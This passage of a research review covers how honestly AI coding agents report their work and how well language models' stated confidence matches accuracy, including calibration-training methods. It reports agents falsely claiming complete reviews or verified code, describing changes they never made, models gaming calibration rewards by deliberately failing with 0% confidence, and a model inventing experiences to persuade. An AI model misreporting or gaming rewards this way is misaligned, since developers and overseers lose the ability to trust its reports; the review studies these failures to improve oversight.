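| Left files unread and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 76.8% |

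Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read part of every file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and only 1.8% when they had not. The false claim didn't cause the misses, but it removed the reader's reason to look for them.

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew the review was incomplete. Many of these admissions came from the proof task, whose defects were generally harder to find, so the mix of tasks affects the comparison between the rows.

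In another experiment with six of the models, agents read more of the files when they had to delegate parts of the review to other agents. However, when the review was still incomplete, the final response did not disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, but they didn't test this. They designed the tasks to make a thorough review demanding, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so their rates don't apply to agents' work in general. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, confirmed only 13 false claims of completion. The two agents whose logs the author could check had run the tests before their final message in all 288 steps.

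### Claims of completion and admissions of failure

A report can be more trustworthy when it contains bad news. In *AgentSWE* (October 2026), Wang, Qian and colleagues had coding agents build or improve other AI agents. They then compared 61 of the coding agents' final reports with records of the work, including feedback from test runs. Of these reports, 42 came from attempts to build an agent from scratch and 19 from attempts to improve an existing one.

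The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, but the reports are not fully independent because the same few models wrote them all.

In four of the nine contradicted reports, the coding agent claimed that the code worked or that it had verified the code, but it had never run the final version. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the program it submitted differed from every version it had run.

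The other 31 claims of completion could still have been wrong. The researchers counted a report as unsupported only if it conflicted with records from the development work, so a program's later failure on new cases didn't count. Such failures were common. Even the agents that the best model built from scratch averaged only 19 out of 100 on cases the model had not seen.

A developer can therefore reasonably trust an admission of unfinished work more than a claim of success. But 21 reports are too few to rule out false admissions, whose rate could be as high as about 16% (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval). Even when an agent admits that some work is unfinished, the rest may contain errors.

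### What reviewers say they need

Developers often encounter agents' reports in pull requests. A pull request is a proposal to change a project, with a description of what the changes do. Other developers can review the changes before someone merges (accepts) them. Coding agents can now write both the changes and the description.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) reports a survey of 239 software practitioners from 31 countries on how they review pull requests from people and from AI. Nearly two thirds (64.9%) initially trusted code from AI less. If they couldn't resolve a doubt in time, 43.9% would block an AI-written pull request, and 19.4% would block a human-written one.

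| What most often persuades a reviewer to approve | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| The reviewer's own reasoning through critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| An explanation from the person responsible, or (for AI) the description | 15.9% | 8.8% |

The drop for explanations was not significant after correction. The respondents also said that when AI had written the code, they spent a smaller share of their review time on the description and a larger share on running the code and checking the tests. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

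If reviewers work this way, a confident description should have limited influence on them. But the survey recorded what people say they do, and reviewers may act differently. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as written by a human or by AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

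### Careful review and hurried approval

A survey suggests that developers know agents' reports can be wrong. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues questioned 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said they often saw an agent report that work was complete when parts were missing or broken.

Half of respondents agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code that agents produce.

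Developers also have to approve some of an agent's actions, such as running a command or reading a file that contains passwords. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference was not significant. Approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought can be sensible, so these figures don't measure mistakes.

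Only 20% said they logged or audited agents' actions. Without a log or audit, developers may miss false reports, because they often can't tell from the code alone whether an agent ran the tests or read every file.

The survey relied on developers' own accounts, and the researchers had to remove many suspicious responses, including some from bots. The researchers asked about general habits and did not link any particular false report from an agent to a decision.

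### Descriptions and merge decisions

Pull request records show what people accepted, but make it hard to tell why. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, February 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents. OpenAI Codex used the most headings and lists in its descriptions and had the highest merge rate, at 82.6%. GitHub Copilot had the lowest, at 43.0%.

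These associations don't show that a well-organized description persuades reviewers. Codex also made smaller changes, and the agents may have worked on different tasks in projects with different rules. Half of Codex's completed pull requests were merged or closed within about a minute, which leaves little time to study a description. Watanabe and colleagues make no causal claim. They measured features such as length and politeness, not confidence or accuracy.

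Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined whether agents' descriptions of their pull requests matched the code. Among 23,247 pull requests from five agents, they found 406 (1.7%) with descriptions that were seriously inconsistent with the code. Most commonly, the agent described changes it had not made. People accepted 28.3% of these pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest.

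The 1.7% is much lower than the 37% in Yang and colleagues' random sample, but Gong and colleagues counted only serious mismatches between a description and the code. Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim, including claims about tests and deployment.

The lower acceptance rate suggests that reviewers often notice a bad mismatch, or that these pull requests have other problems too. Still, people accepted about 115 of them. That is the closest available evidence on whether false reports get past review, but it doesn't show how many of the 115 contained faulty code, because a description can promise a missing feature while the submitted code works properly.

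### From a false report to accepted faulty code

No available study measures how often a false report leads someone to accept faulty code. An estimate would need the share of reports that are false, the share of those that conceal a fault, and how often people accept the faulty code because of the report. Yang and colleagues' random sample gives a rough figure for only the first. Multiplying that figure by the 28.3% acceptance rate would be misleading, because that rate is for a different kind of error.

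Even a count of faulty pull requests merged with false reports would not show how many were merged because of those reports, since reviewers might have accepted some of them with an accurate report. An experiment could give reviewers the same faulty change with an accurate report, a false claim of success or a heavily hedged report, and record whether they find the fault. It would also need to include correct changes, to test whether the hedged report makes reviewers reject good work. Yang and colleagues propose a similar set of three reports for the same work, but to score agents rather than to test readers.

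## How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy

Researchers assess a model's stated confidence by collecting many such statements and checking how often the answers are right. They can't judge it from a log, which can show whether an agent ran the tests but not whether it should be 90% confident in its answer. Most of this work uses general-knowledge questions, which are easier to grade than code.

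### Models in 2023 rarely hedged

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave nine models 284 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The models included GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Claude 2, all now several generations old. When the prompt contained only the question, 5% of replies had a confidence marker. The share rose to 16% when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 65% when they asked for expressions of confidence.

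The models expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of the answers with a marker of certainty, such as "I'm confident", were wrong. Hedged answers were wrong 68% of the time, so the markers were somewhat informative, but an answer marked as certain was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

The researchers then tested how people respond to such wording by showing 25 people questions about little-known capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's". People relied on the AI about 90% of the time when it sounded certain or made a plain statement. When it hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. These effects are much larger than in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, probably because people had only the wording to judge by.

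Three further groups played 50 rounds in which they saw the AI's whole answer and learned after each choice whether it was a good one. People whose AI hedged only its wrong answers made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group's AI gave five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds. This group made the right choice 76% of the time in the misleading rounds and only 86% of the time afterwards, even though the wording was accurate again. The third group, whose AI had instead hedged five right answers, recovered to 98%.

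Early overconfidence therefore seems to do more lasting damage than early hedging. But the groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants. Participants also got feedback every time, which developers often don't get on the security of their code.

Zhou and colleagues traced some of the overconfidence to preference training. In preference training, people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Base models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the preference-trained versions did the opposite.

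A publicly available reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to markers of certainty and −1.86 to hedges. The replies it scored contained only opening words such as "I think it's", so the penalty was for the wording, not a wrong answer. In the human preference data used to train that model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. The difference is small, and people may have rejected some hedged texts because they were worse in other ways.

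Hedging seems to have become more common. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged a quarter of their wrong answers, though they were answering different questions.

### Consistent use of "probably" and "almost certain"

A model could use "probably" differently from people and still be informative, as long as it always used the word at about the same level of confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026) tested 13 models for this consistency, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. The researchers told each model to use an uncertainty marker when it was uncertain.

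For each marker, such as "I think", the researchers collected the sentences where a model used it. They estimated that the model was more confident in a sentence when fewer of its other answers to the same question contradicted that sentence. They then averaged these estimates to get the marker's value for that model and set of questions.

These values predicted the model's confidence in new sentences from the same set with an average error of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. On a different set, the error was 12 to 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points. A developer who learned how much confidence an assistant's "probably" signals on one kind of task could therefore badly misjudge it on another.

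Different markers also had similar values. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error on new sets but also the least variation between markers, so its wording was consistent partly because most of its phrases corresponded to nearly the same confidence.

Most models ranked their markers in a similar order on different sets. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.86 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.88. However, these scores included plain statements as one of the markers. Without them, the scores fell to 0.39 and 0.27. Readers can therefore learn more from whether these models hedge at all than from which hedge they use.

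### When "very likely" means less than "I think"

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how models and people use phrases such as "very likely". They compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases from psychology studies. They had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answer science exam questions using such phrases, and calculated the probability for each phrase that best predicted whether the model's answers were correct.

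| Phrase | Probability according to people | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "Very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

If GPT-4o tells a developer that a function is "very likely" safe for storing passwords, she would take this to mean a probability of about 85%, but the fitted probability is 36%. She would be less confident if it said "I think" the function is safe, although the fitted probability for that phrase is twice as high.

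These values reflect how often the answers were right, not what GPT-4o would say the phrases mean. They come from science questions, so they may not apply to code. The exact numbers are doubtful because the fitted value is 0 for "likely" and exactly 1 for "absolutely certain", which suggests that some phrases were rare or that the values were rescaled.

An assistant's maker could use fitted values to translate a model's confidence phrases into more accurate ones. When Duan and colleagues interpreted GPT-4o's phrases as people do, the AUROC on a set of school mathematics problems was 0.41, which is worse than chance. With fitted values, it was about 0.6 on those problems and 0.70 on the science questions. Translation can't recover information that the model's choice of words doesn't contain.

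### Confidence as a number

Models do much better on some questions when asked for a number. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to answer 100 trivia questions and give a confidence with each answer. They excluded one question because its correct answer was disputed. DeepSeek had an AUROC of 0.956 and an expected calibration error of 0.029, while Sonnet had an AUROC of 0.937 and an expected calibration error of 0.048. At least on trivia, these models could state their confidence accurately without special training.

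The results are sensitive to single errors because DeepSeek made only nine and Sonnet eight. If DeepSeek had made one more error, and its stated confidence had been higher for that error than for any right answer, its AUROC would have been 0.86.

The researchers also kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in different words. In one version, they asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer was correct. In another, they asked for the probability that it was incorrect and subtracted it from 100%. Compared with an earlier request about the same answers, the stated confidence changed by an average of 4.3 to 8.4 percentage points, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. If an assistant hedged every answer below 80%, some of its hedges would therefore depend on how its maker phrased the request.

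Calibration also depended on when the model was asked for its confidence. DeepSeek was well calibrated when it gave its confidence along with the answer. When Meyer and colleagues asked for its confidence separately, after it had answered, it averaged 78%, although 91% of the answers were right. A calibration figure therefore applies only to the model and the way of asking that were tested.

Measuring confidence by asking the same question several times was less informative. Each model answered every question three more times, and the agreement of these answers with the first served as the confidence score. This score had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers repeated the mistake.

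The automatic grading marked seven correct answers wrong. Any confident answer among them would have looked like overconfidence. The researchers checked only the answers marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answers marked right.

### Deciding whether code is correct

Grading code is harder because a correct program can be written in many ways. Researchers can require an exact match with the code a human wrote, which counts every other correct version as wrong, or they can run tests, which pass any code that produces the results the tests check for.

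Measuring accuracy by running tests gives different results from checking whether the code matches the original. Spiess and colleagues had GPT-3.5 complete 1,988 lines in real Python projects. The projects' tests passed for 33% of the completions, but only 24% matched the original line. Of the exact matches, 6.9% failed a test, mainly because those tests depended on things like the network connection. A model that gave each completion a 33% chance of being right would be well calibrated if judged by the tests but overconfident if judged by exact matches.

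The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 to state its confidence in each completion. The stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.43 (lower is better), compared with 0.22 for always stating the model's overall success rate. Its expected calibration error was 0.42.

Platt scaling, which adjusts confidence scores to fit known outcomes, greatly reduced the measured calibration error, but it did this by moving almost every stated confidence to the overall success rate, which Spiess and colleagues call "bucket collapse". The corrected scores can't identify which completions are wrong. Koohestani and colleagues' corrected scores for suggestions in code editors have much the same problem.

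The best method showed GPT-3.5 five similar completions, each labeled correct or incorrect, and then asked whether the new one was correct. The probability the model gave to "true" was used as its confidence. After rescaling, these confidence values had a Brier score 15% lower than always stating the overall success rate. Using five randomly chosen examples instead brought no improvement.

Corrections also transferred poorly between tasks. When the researchers fitted a correction to line completions and applied it to whole functions, the average calibration error rose from 0.08 to 0.54. A company that corrects an assistant's confidence on routine completions can't assume the correction will work for security code.

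### One score for a long program

A single confidence score for a long program can hide the part that is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model fixes a bug by rewriting a 100-token function. It copies 99 tokens from the old version with a probability of 99% each, and the fix depends on whether the remaining token should be `<` or `<=`. If the model gives its choice a probability of 55%, the fix is little better than a coin toss, but the average token probability for the function is still 98.6%. If it gives its choice 99%, the average rises only to 99%.

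In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest using the lowest token probability instead, which would be 55% in the first case and 99% in the second. They tested this in April 2026 with 14 open models on three tasks: fixing 777 bugs, repairing 1,041 vulnerabilities and making the changes requested in 900 reviewer comments. They applied Platt scaling to all the scores.

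The lowest probability usually worked better than the average. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B fixed bugs, the lowest probability had a better Brier score (0.16, compared with 0.21 for the average). The average had a lower calibration error (0.03 compared with 0.05), but only because it gave nearly all the fixes similar scores.

The advantage was less clear for the reviewers' comments, which often allow several good solutions. In those cases, a low probability can be harmless, as with the variable name `fingerprint` in the earlier password example.

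These scores come from token probabilities. A single stated confidence for the whole program also doesn't show which lines are doubtful, and it depends on the program's length. If each line had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 50-line program would have only a 61% chance of being entirely right.

Llama-3.1-70B's success rate at repairing vulnerabilities depended heavily on how success was defined. Its repair matched the human one exactly in 9.7% of cases and brought the code closer to the human version in 31.2%. In 72.9%, the repaired code passed an automated scan for known weaknesses, meaning that the repair removed the original warning without causing a new one. A stated confidence of 70% would be about right if success meant passing the scan, but far too high if it meant an exact match.

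The scanner's verdict is the closest of the three to a judgment of security, and it was also the hardest to predict. The success rates and Brier scores that Lin and colleagues report imply that even the lowest token probability improved on a constant forecast's Brier score by at most about 0.01 for any of the 14 models. A scanner can also miss vulnerabilities, so even confidence scores that predicted its verdict well would be weak evidence of security.

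### Stated confidence that code is secure

Insecure code can pass ordinary tests, so a model could be perfectly calibrated about passing them and still be 95% confident in a function that stores passwords with MD5. To measure calibration on security, researchers have to ask for the model's confidence that the code is secure, then attack the code to check.

Siddiq and colleagues had the model write programs for the 100 Python tasks described earlier. After each program, they asked it in a separate request for the probability that the code was secure. The table shows averages over six temperature settings, which control how varied a model's output is.

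| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that worked and resisted the attacks | 14.1% | 16.8% | 6.2% |
| Other programs with a stated confidence of 80% or more | 33.9% | 17.5% | 38.3% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error for working programs only | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

The second row is a share of all programs, but at one point the paper treats GPT-4o-mini's figure as the share of high-confidence programs that were insecure. That makes high confidence look fairly reliable. The real share must be much higher, at least 71% even if all of GPT-4o-mini's secure programs received high confidence. The minimum is 51% for Gemini and 86% for Qwen. Another table in the paper gives lower rates for what seems to be the same test, but the minimums based on those rates are still 55% for GPT-4o-mini, 36% for Gemini and 59%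 for Qwen.

Some of these programs didn't work, and the researchers counted those as insecure. That is unfair to the models, because they were told to assume that the code passed its functional tests. In the last row of the table, which corrects for this, the calibration errors are 31% to 39% lower but still large.

Asking models to list possible vulnerabilities before stating their confidence does not reliably prevent overconfidence. When GPT-4o-mini was asked to do this at the lowest temperature, it gave high confidence to insecure code in 42% of all cases, more than when it stated its confidence directly. At the highest temperature, the share was 1%.

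The models were even more overconfident about larger projects. The researchers asked them to repair 125 real vulnerabilities in C, Java, PHP and Python projects. Only 16.4% of GPT-4o-mini's repairs were secure, yet it stated at least 80% confidence in nearly all of the insecure ones. The other two models did so for about 80% of their insecure repairs. Many repairs failed because the project no longer compiled, but the calibration error was still about 0.5 for repairs that did compile.

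The experiments date from February 2026 and tested small or older models, so they can't show how accurately the strongest current models judge the security of their own code. Claude Sonnet 5's good results on trivia don't show this either.

Siddiq and colleagues recommend using stated confidence to decide which code people should review first. This could work even with badly calibrated scores, as long as insecure programs tend to get lower scores than secure ones. But the paper doesn't report an AUROC or any similar measure for stated confidence, so it's unclear whether they do. The researchers used corrected confidence scores to select programs for automatic repair and concluded that the scores correctly identified risky code. However, 85% to 94% of the programs in that test failed the security standard, so almost any selection would have consisted mostly of risky code.

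## Training models to say how sure they are

Platt scaling corrects confidence scores after a model has produced them. Researchers have also tried to train models to state their confidence accurately, partly to counteract preference training, which discourages models from expressing doubt. Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on stated uncertainty and found that most used only numbers, not words, to express it.

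Better calibration scores don't guarantee better decisions, so some researchers test whether a simulated reader, usually another language model, makes better decisions with the trained model's answers. A few have run such tests with people, who made better decisions in small tests on trivia and in a larger one on recognizing AI-written text. No known study has tested any of these methods with developers.

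### A penalty for inaccurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question many times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reasoning models usually receive 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, this training encourages guessing and does nothing to make the model's confidence accurate.

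Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Their method is called RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". After each answer, the model states its confidence *q* as a number from 0 to 1, and the reward is:

reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − *q*)²

reward for a wrong answer = 0 − *q*²

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. Its expected penalty then depends on the confidence it states:

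| Stated confidence | Penalty if right (70% chance) | Penalty if wrong (30% chance) | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The model does best by stating 70%. For any chance *p* of being right, the calculation simplifies to:

expected penalty = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The stated confidence has no effect on the first part, and the second part is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if stating the true probability earns the best expected score. The researchers only need to check whether each answer is right, without knowing that the true chance is 70%. Over many questions, the penalties push the stated confidence towards the true chance.

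### When a deliberately wrong answer scores best

A model could also avoid the penalty by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. RLCR's reward for right answers prevents this. If a model has probability *p* of being right and states that as its confidence, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². A model with a 70% chance of being right can therefore expect 0.49 for a real attempt and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

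When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the penalty, its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made its expected calibration error (ECE) a perfect 0.

The penalty must also not be too large. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards encourage both right answers and accurate confidence. If the squared error counts *k* times, the expected reward for a real attempt with accurate confidence is:

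expected reward = *p* − *k* × *p*(1 − *p*)

This is negative whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/*k*. If the penalty counts double, for example, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher reward on every question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right. In the researchers' experiments on practical question sets, some models trained with such rewards learned to fail selectively, while rewards that met the researchers' conditions helped prevent this.

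Another common penalty, based on logarithms, has the same weakness. Damani and colleagues tested it on a guessing game with five options, where the model was usually very unsure. With the logarithmic penalty, the model gave an invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. With the squared penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time. The logarithmic penalty did not cause this problem on ordinary factual questions.

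### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on either factual or mathematical questions. The factual questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires combining information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

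| Test questions | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar sets | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six unfamiliar sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Ordinary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Five unfamiliar sets | Ordinary | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
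| Five unfamiliar sets | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

After ordinary training, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR greatly improved calibration and also improved discrimination, with little change in accuracy. None of the test sets involved code.

Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence improved calibration much less than training with the penalty did. The instruction lowered the model's ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

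On mathematics, a separate model trained to judge the answers had the same ECE as RLCR (0.10) but a higher AUROC (0.78, compared with 0.67). An assistant that bases its hedges on a separate judge model might therefore be better at hedging on wrong answers than one that relies on its own stated confidence, though running two large models costs more.

### ConfTuner and hedges in words

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the squared error without reinforcement learning. The model first answers a question, then assigns a probability to each possible confidence from 0 to 100. The loss is the average squared error of these confidences, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the model is 60% likely to state "90" and 40% likely to state "50". If its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.5² ≈ 0.59. Training reduces this loss by making the model more likely to state lower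 numbers for such answers.

The method needed only 2,000 questions and four minutes of training on four graphics processors. Averaged over five question sets, Llama-3.1-8B's ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67. Two other small models also improved, though one still had an average ECE of 0.29.

The researchers also checked whether training with numbers improved the model's wording. They asked the trained Llama model to express its uncertainty in its own words, and it produced hedges such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". GPT-4o then estimated a percentage confidence from the wording. These estimates had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the untrained model, and an ECE of 0.15, compared with 0.19. The training therefore made the hedges somewhat more informative, at least to another language model.

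Li and colleagues tested whether models' confidence was useful by having the models act on it. For example, accuracy improved when a model revised its low-confidence answers or passed them to GPT-4o. The experiments had no human participants.

### The closest results for code

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested calibration training on code as well as mathematics. They argue that a single reward for accuracy and confidence makes training harder, because making right answers more likely also tends to raise the model's confidence, even when the model is overconfident and needs its confidence lowered.

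In their method, DCPO, the reward for a right answer affects only the model's reasoning and answer, while the reward for accurate confidence affects only the confidence statement. The researchers also have the model answer each question several times and use the share of right answers as part of the target for its confidence. This gives a steadier signal than a single right or wrong result.

On five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128. DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary training, and its accuracy was 4.3% higher than RLCR's. Ma and colleagues also report that DCPO best balanced accuracy and calibration on code generation benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench and HumanEval+.

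Ma and colleagues' finding that RLCR reduces accuracy seems to conflict with the results in the table above, where accuracy hardly changed. The two teams used different models, and Ma and colleagues compared the methods on difficult competition problems. The theories are easier to reconcile, because Damani and colleagues proved that their reward is highest for a model with the best answers and accurate confidence, which doesn't guarantee that training will reach this point without losing accuracy.

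The more serious limitation for security is that LiveCodeBench and HumanEval+ score programs with functional tests. If a password function that uses MD5 passes such tests, a reward like RLCR's treats it as correct. A model that stated 95% confidence in the function would receive a reward of 0.9975, so training would reinforce its confidence in vulnerable code. If the reward also required code to pass exploit tests, the function would fail and the same stated confidence would receive −0.90. Siddiq and colleagues used exploit tests to measure calibration, but no known study has used them to train it.

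A coding agent's confidence estimate would have to cover a whole task to be useful. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents to state the probability that their current attempt would succeed. The agents did simulated household tasks and online shopping, so the results don't cover code. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) points out that an agent's actions may also not match its stated confidence. For example, a coding agent could report a 40% chance of success and still submit its changes instead of asking for help.

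### Loss of calibration on unfamiliar tasks

Calibration often gets worse when a model answers questions unlike those it was trained on. After training on HotpotQA, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.03 on similar questions but 0.21 on the six unfamiliar sets. That was still much better than the result of ordinary training, but the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

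ConfTuner's results varied similarly. The Llama model's ECE was 0.04 on HotpotQA and 0.20 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The persistent belief that MD5 is secure is a similar misconception. Another model, Ministral-8B, had an AUROC of 0.79 on HotpotQA but 0.51, close to chance, on a set that required unstated reasoning steps.

A model can also appear well calibrated on an unfamiliar task by coincidence. The ordinarily trained model in Damani and colleagues' study nearly always stated between 85% and 100% confidence. It appeared well calibrated on one set of common-sense questions because about 90% of its answers were right, but it was just as confident on sets where it made many more mistakes. A code assistant that always states 90% confidence could likewise appear well calibrated on routine programming but be badly overconfident about security.

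Meyer and colleagues warn that displaying confidence can falsely reassure users when the test questions differ from real use. They recommend using the displayed confidence to decide what to verify first, not as a guarantee.

### LACIE and the simulated listener

RLCR and ConfTuner reward a model for stating the right number, whatever a reader makes of it. An earlier method, LACIE, was designed around the reader's response. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used two language models, a "speaker" that answers questions and a "listener" that decides whether to accept the answers. They prepared the training data in four steps:

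1. The speaker, Mistral-7B, answered each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times and expressed its confidence in words.
2. The researchers compared each answer with the known correct one, then removed the answer itself from the text, so that the listener would judge mainly the wording.
3. The listener, also Mistral-7B, estimated the probability that it would accept the answer. Anything above 66%, the median, counted as acceptance.
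4. The researchers paired answers to the same question and marked which of the two was better.

The researchers ranked two outcomes as equally best, a right answer that the listener accepted and a wrong answer that it rejected. A rejected right answer was worse, and an accepted wrong answer was worst. They then trained the speaker on about 14,000 pairs of answers to make the better one in each pair more likely.

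With the simulated listener, the method improved AUROC by an average of 20.7 points across three base models and reduced calibration error by 7.8 points. The trained Mistral model hedged more when it was wrong and added more detail when it was right.

### Five people judging trivia answers

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then tested the effect on people. They recruited five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a trivia game in which the answers supposedly came from a teammate. For 100 questions, the workers saw answers from both the original Mistral model and the trained one, and accepted or rejected each answer. The researchers excluded answers to questions the workers said they knew, which left 79 from the original model and 78 from the trained one.

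| | Original model | LACIE model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |
| Correct decisions | 41 of 79 (52%) | 54 of 78 (69%) |

The totals for right and wrong answers are calculated from the paper's counts and percentages. People accepted far fewer wrong answers, a significant drop, and almost as many right ones. Good hedging should produce this pattern, which is quite different from the effect of random hedges in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment.

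Only five people made all the decisions in this trial, so one or two who were unusually sensitive to wording could have affected the result a lot. The participants also had little besides the wording to judge by, since the researchers excluded questions that participants could answer themselves. Developers have more to go on because they can read the code, run it or look up the function.

Part of the improvement may also come from missing answers rather than hedges. In the automatic test, the trained Mistral model gave no usable answer to 25% of questions, up from 0.8%. At that rate, about 20 of the 78 answers in the human trial would have had nothing to accept, unless the researchers left such answers out. "I don't know" can be the best response to a trivia question, but a developer who asks for a password function still needs the function.

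The training could also encourage a model to persuade rather than inform. The original model sometimes supported its answers with invented experiences, such as having read about an event at school. LACIE ranks answers only by whether they are right and whether the listener accepts them, so it doesn't directly discourage inventing reasons that help a right answer get accepted. A coding agent trained this way might learn to say it had run tests when it hadn't, because reviewers more readily accept changes that come with such a claim. To prevent this, the reward would also have to depend on whether the agent's supporting claims match its log.

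### Paragraphs that support accurate forecasts

A long answer can contain many claims, each with a different chance of being right. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if readers of its text can give calibrated probabilities for the answers to related questions.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, now several generations old, in two stages. They first had the model write many paragraphs on the same topic and asked a larger model to combine them into one. If most paragraphs agreed on a claim, the combined text stated it with high confidence. They then trained Llama to write in this style.

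In the second stage, Llama wrote a paragraph about the topic of a trivia question, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers. The reward was the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer:

reward = ln(reader's probability for the right answer)

With a logarithmic reward, the model receives −0.11 if the reader gives the right answer a 90% probability, −0.51 at 60%, and −3.0 at 5%. A paragraph that confidently supports a wrong answer therefore earns a much lower reward than one that presents two answers as plausible. Unlike RLCR, the logarithmic version of this method doesn't reward deliberate failure, because the reward depends on the probability given to the right answer, not on how accurately the model predicts its own errors.

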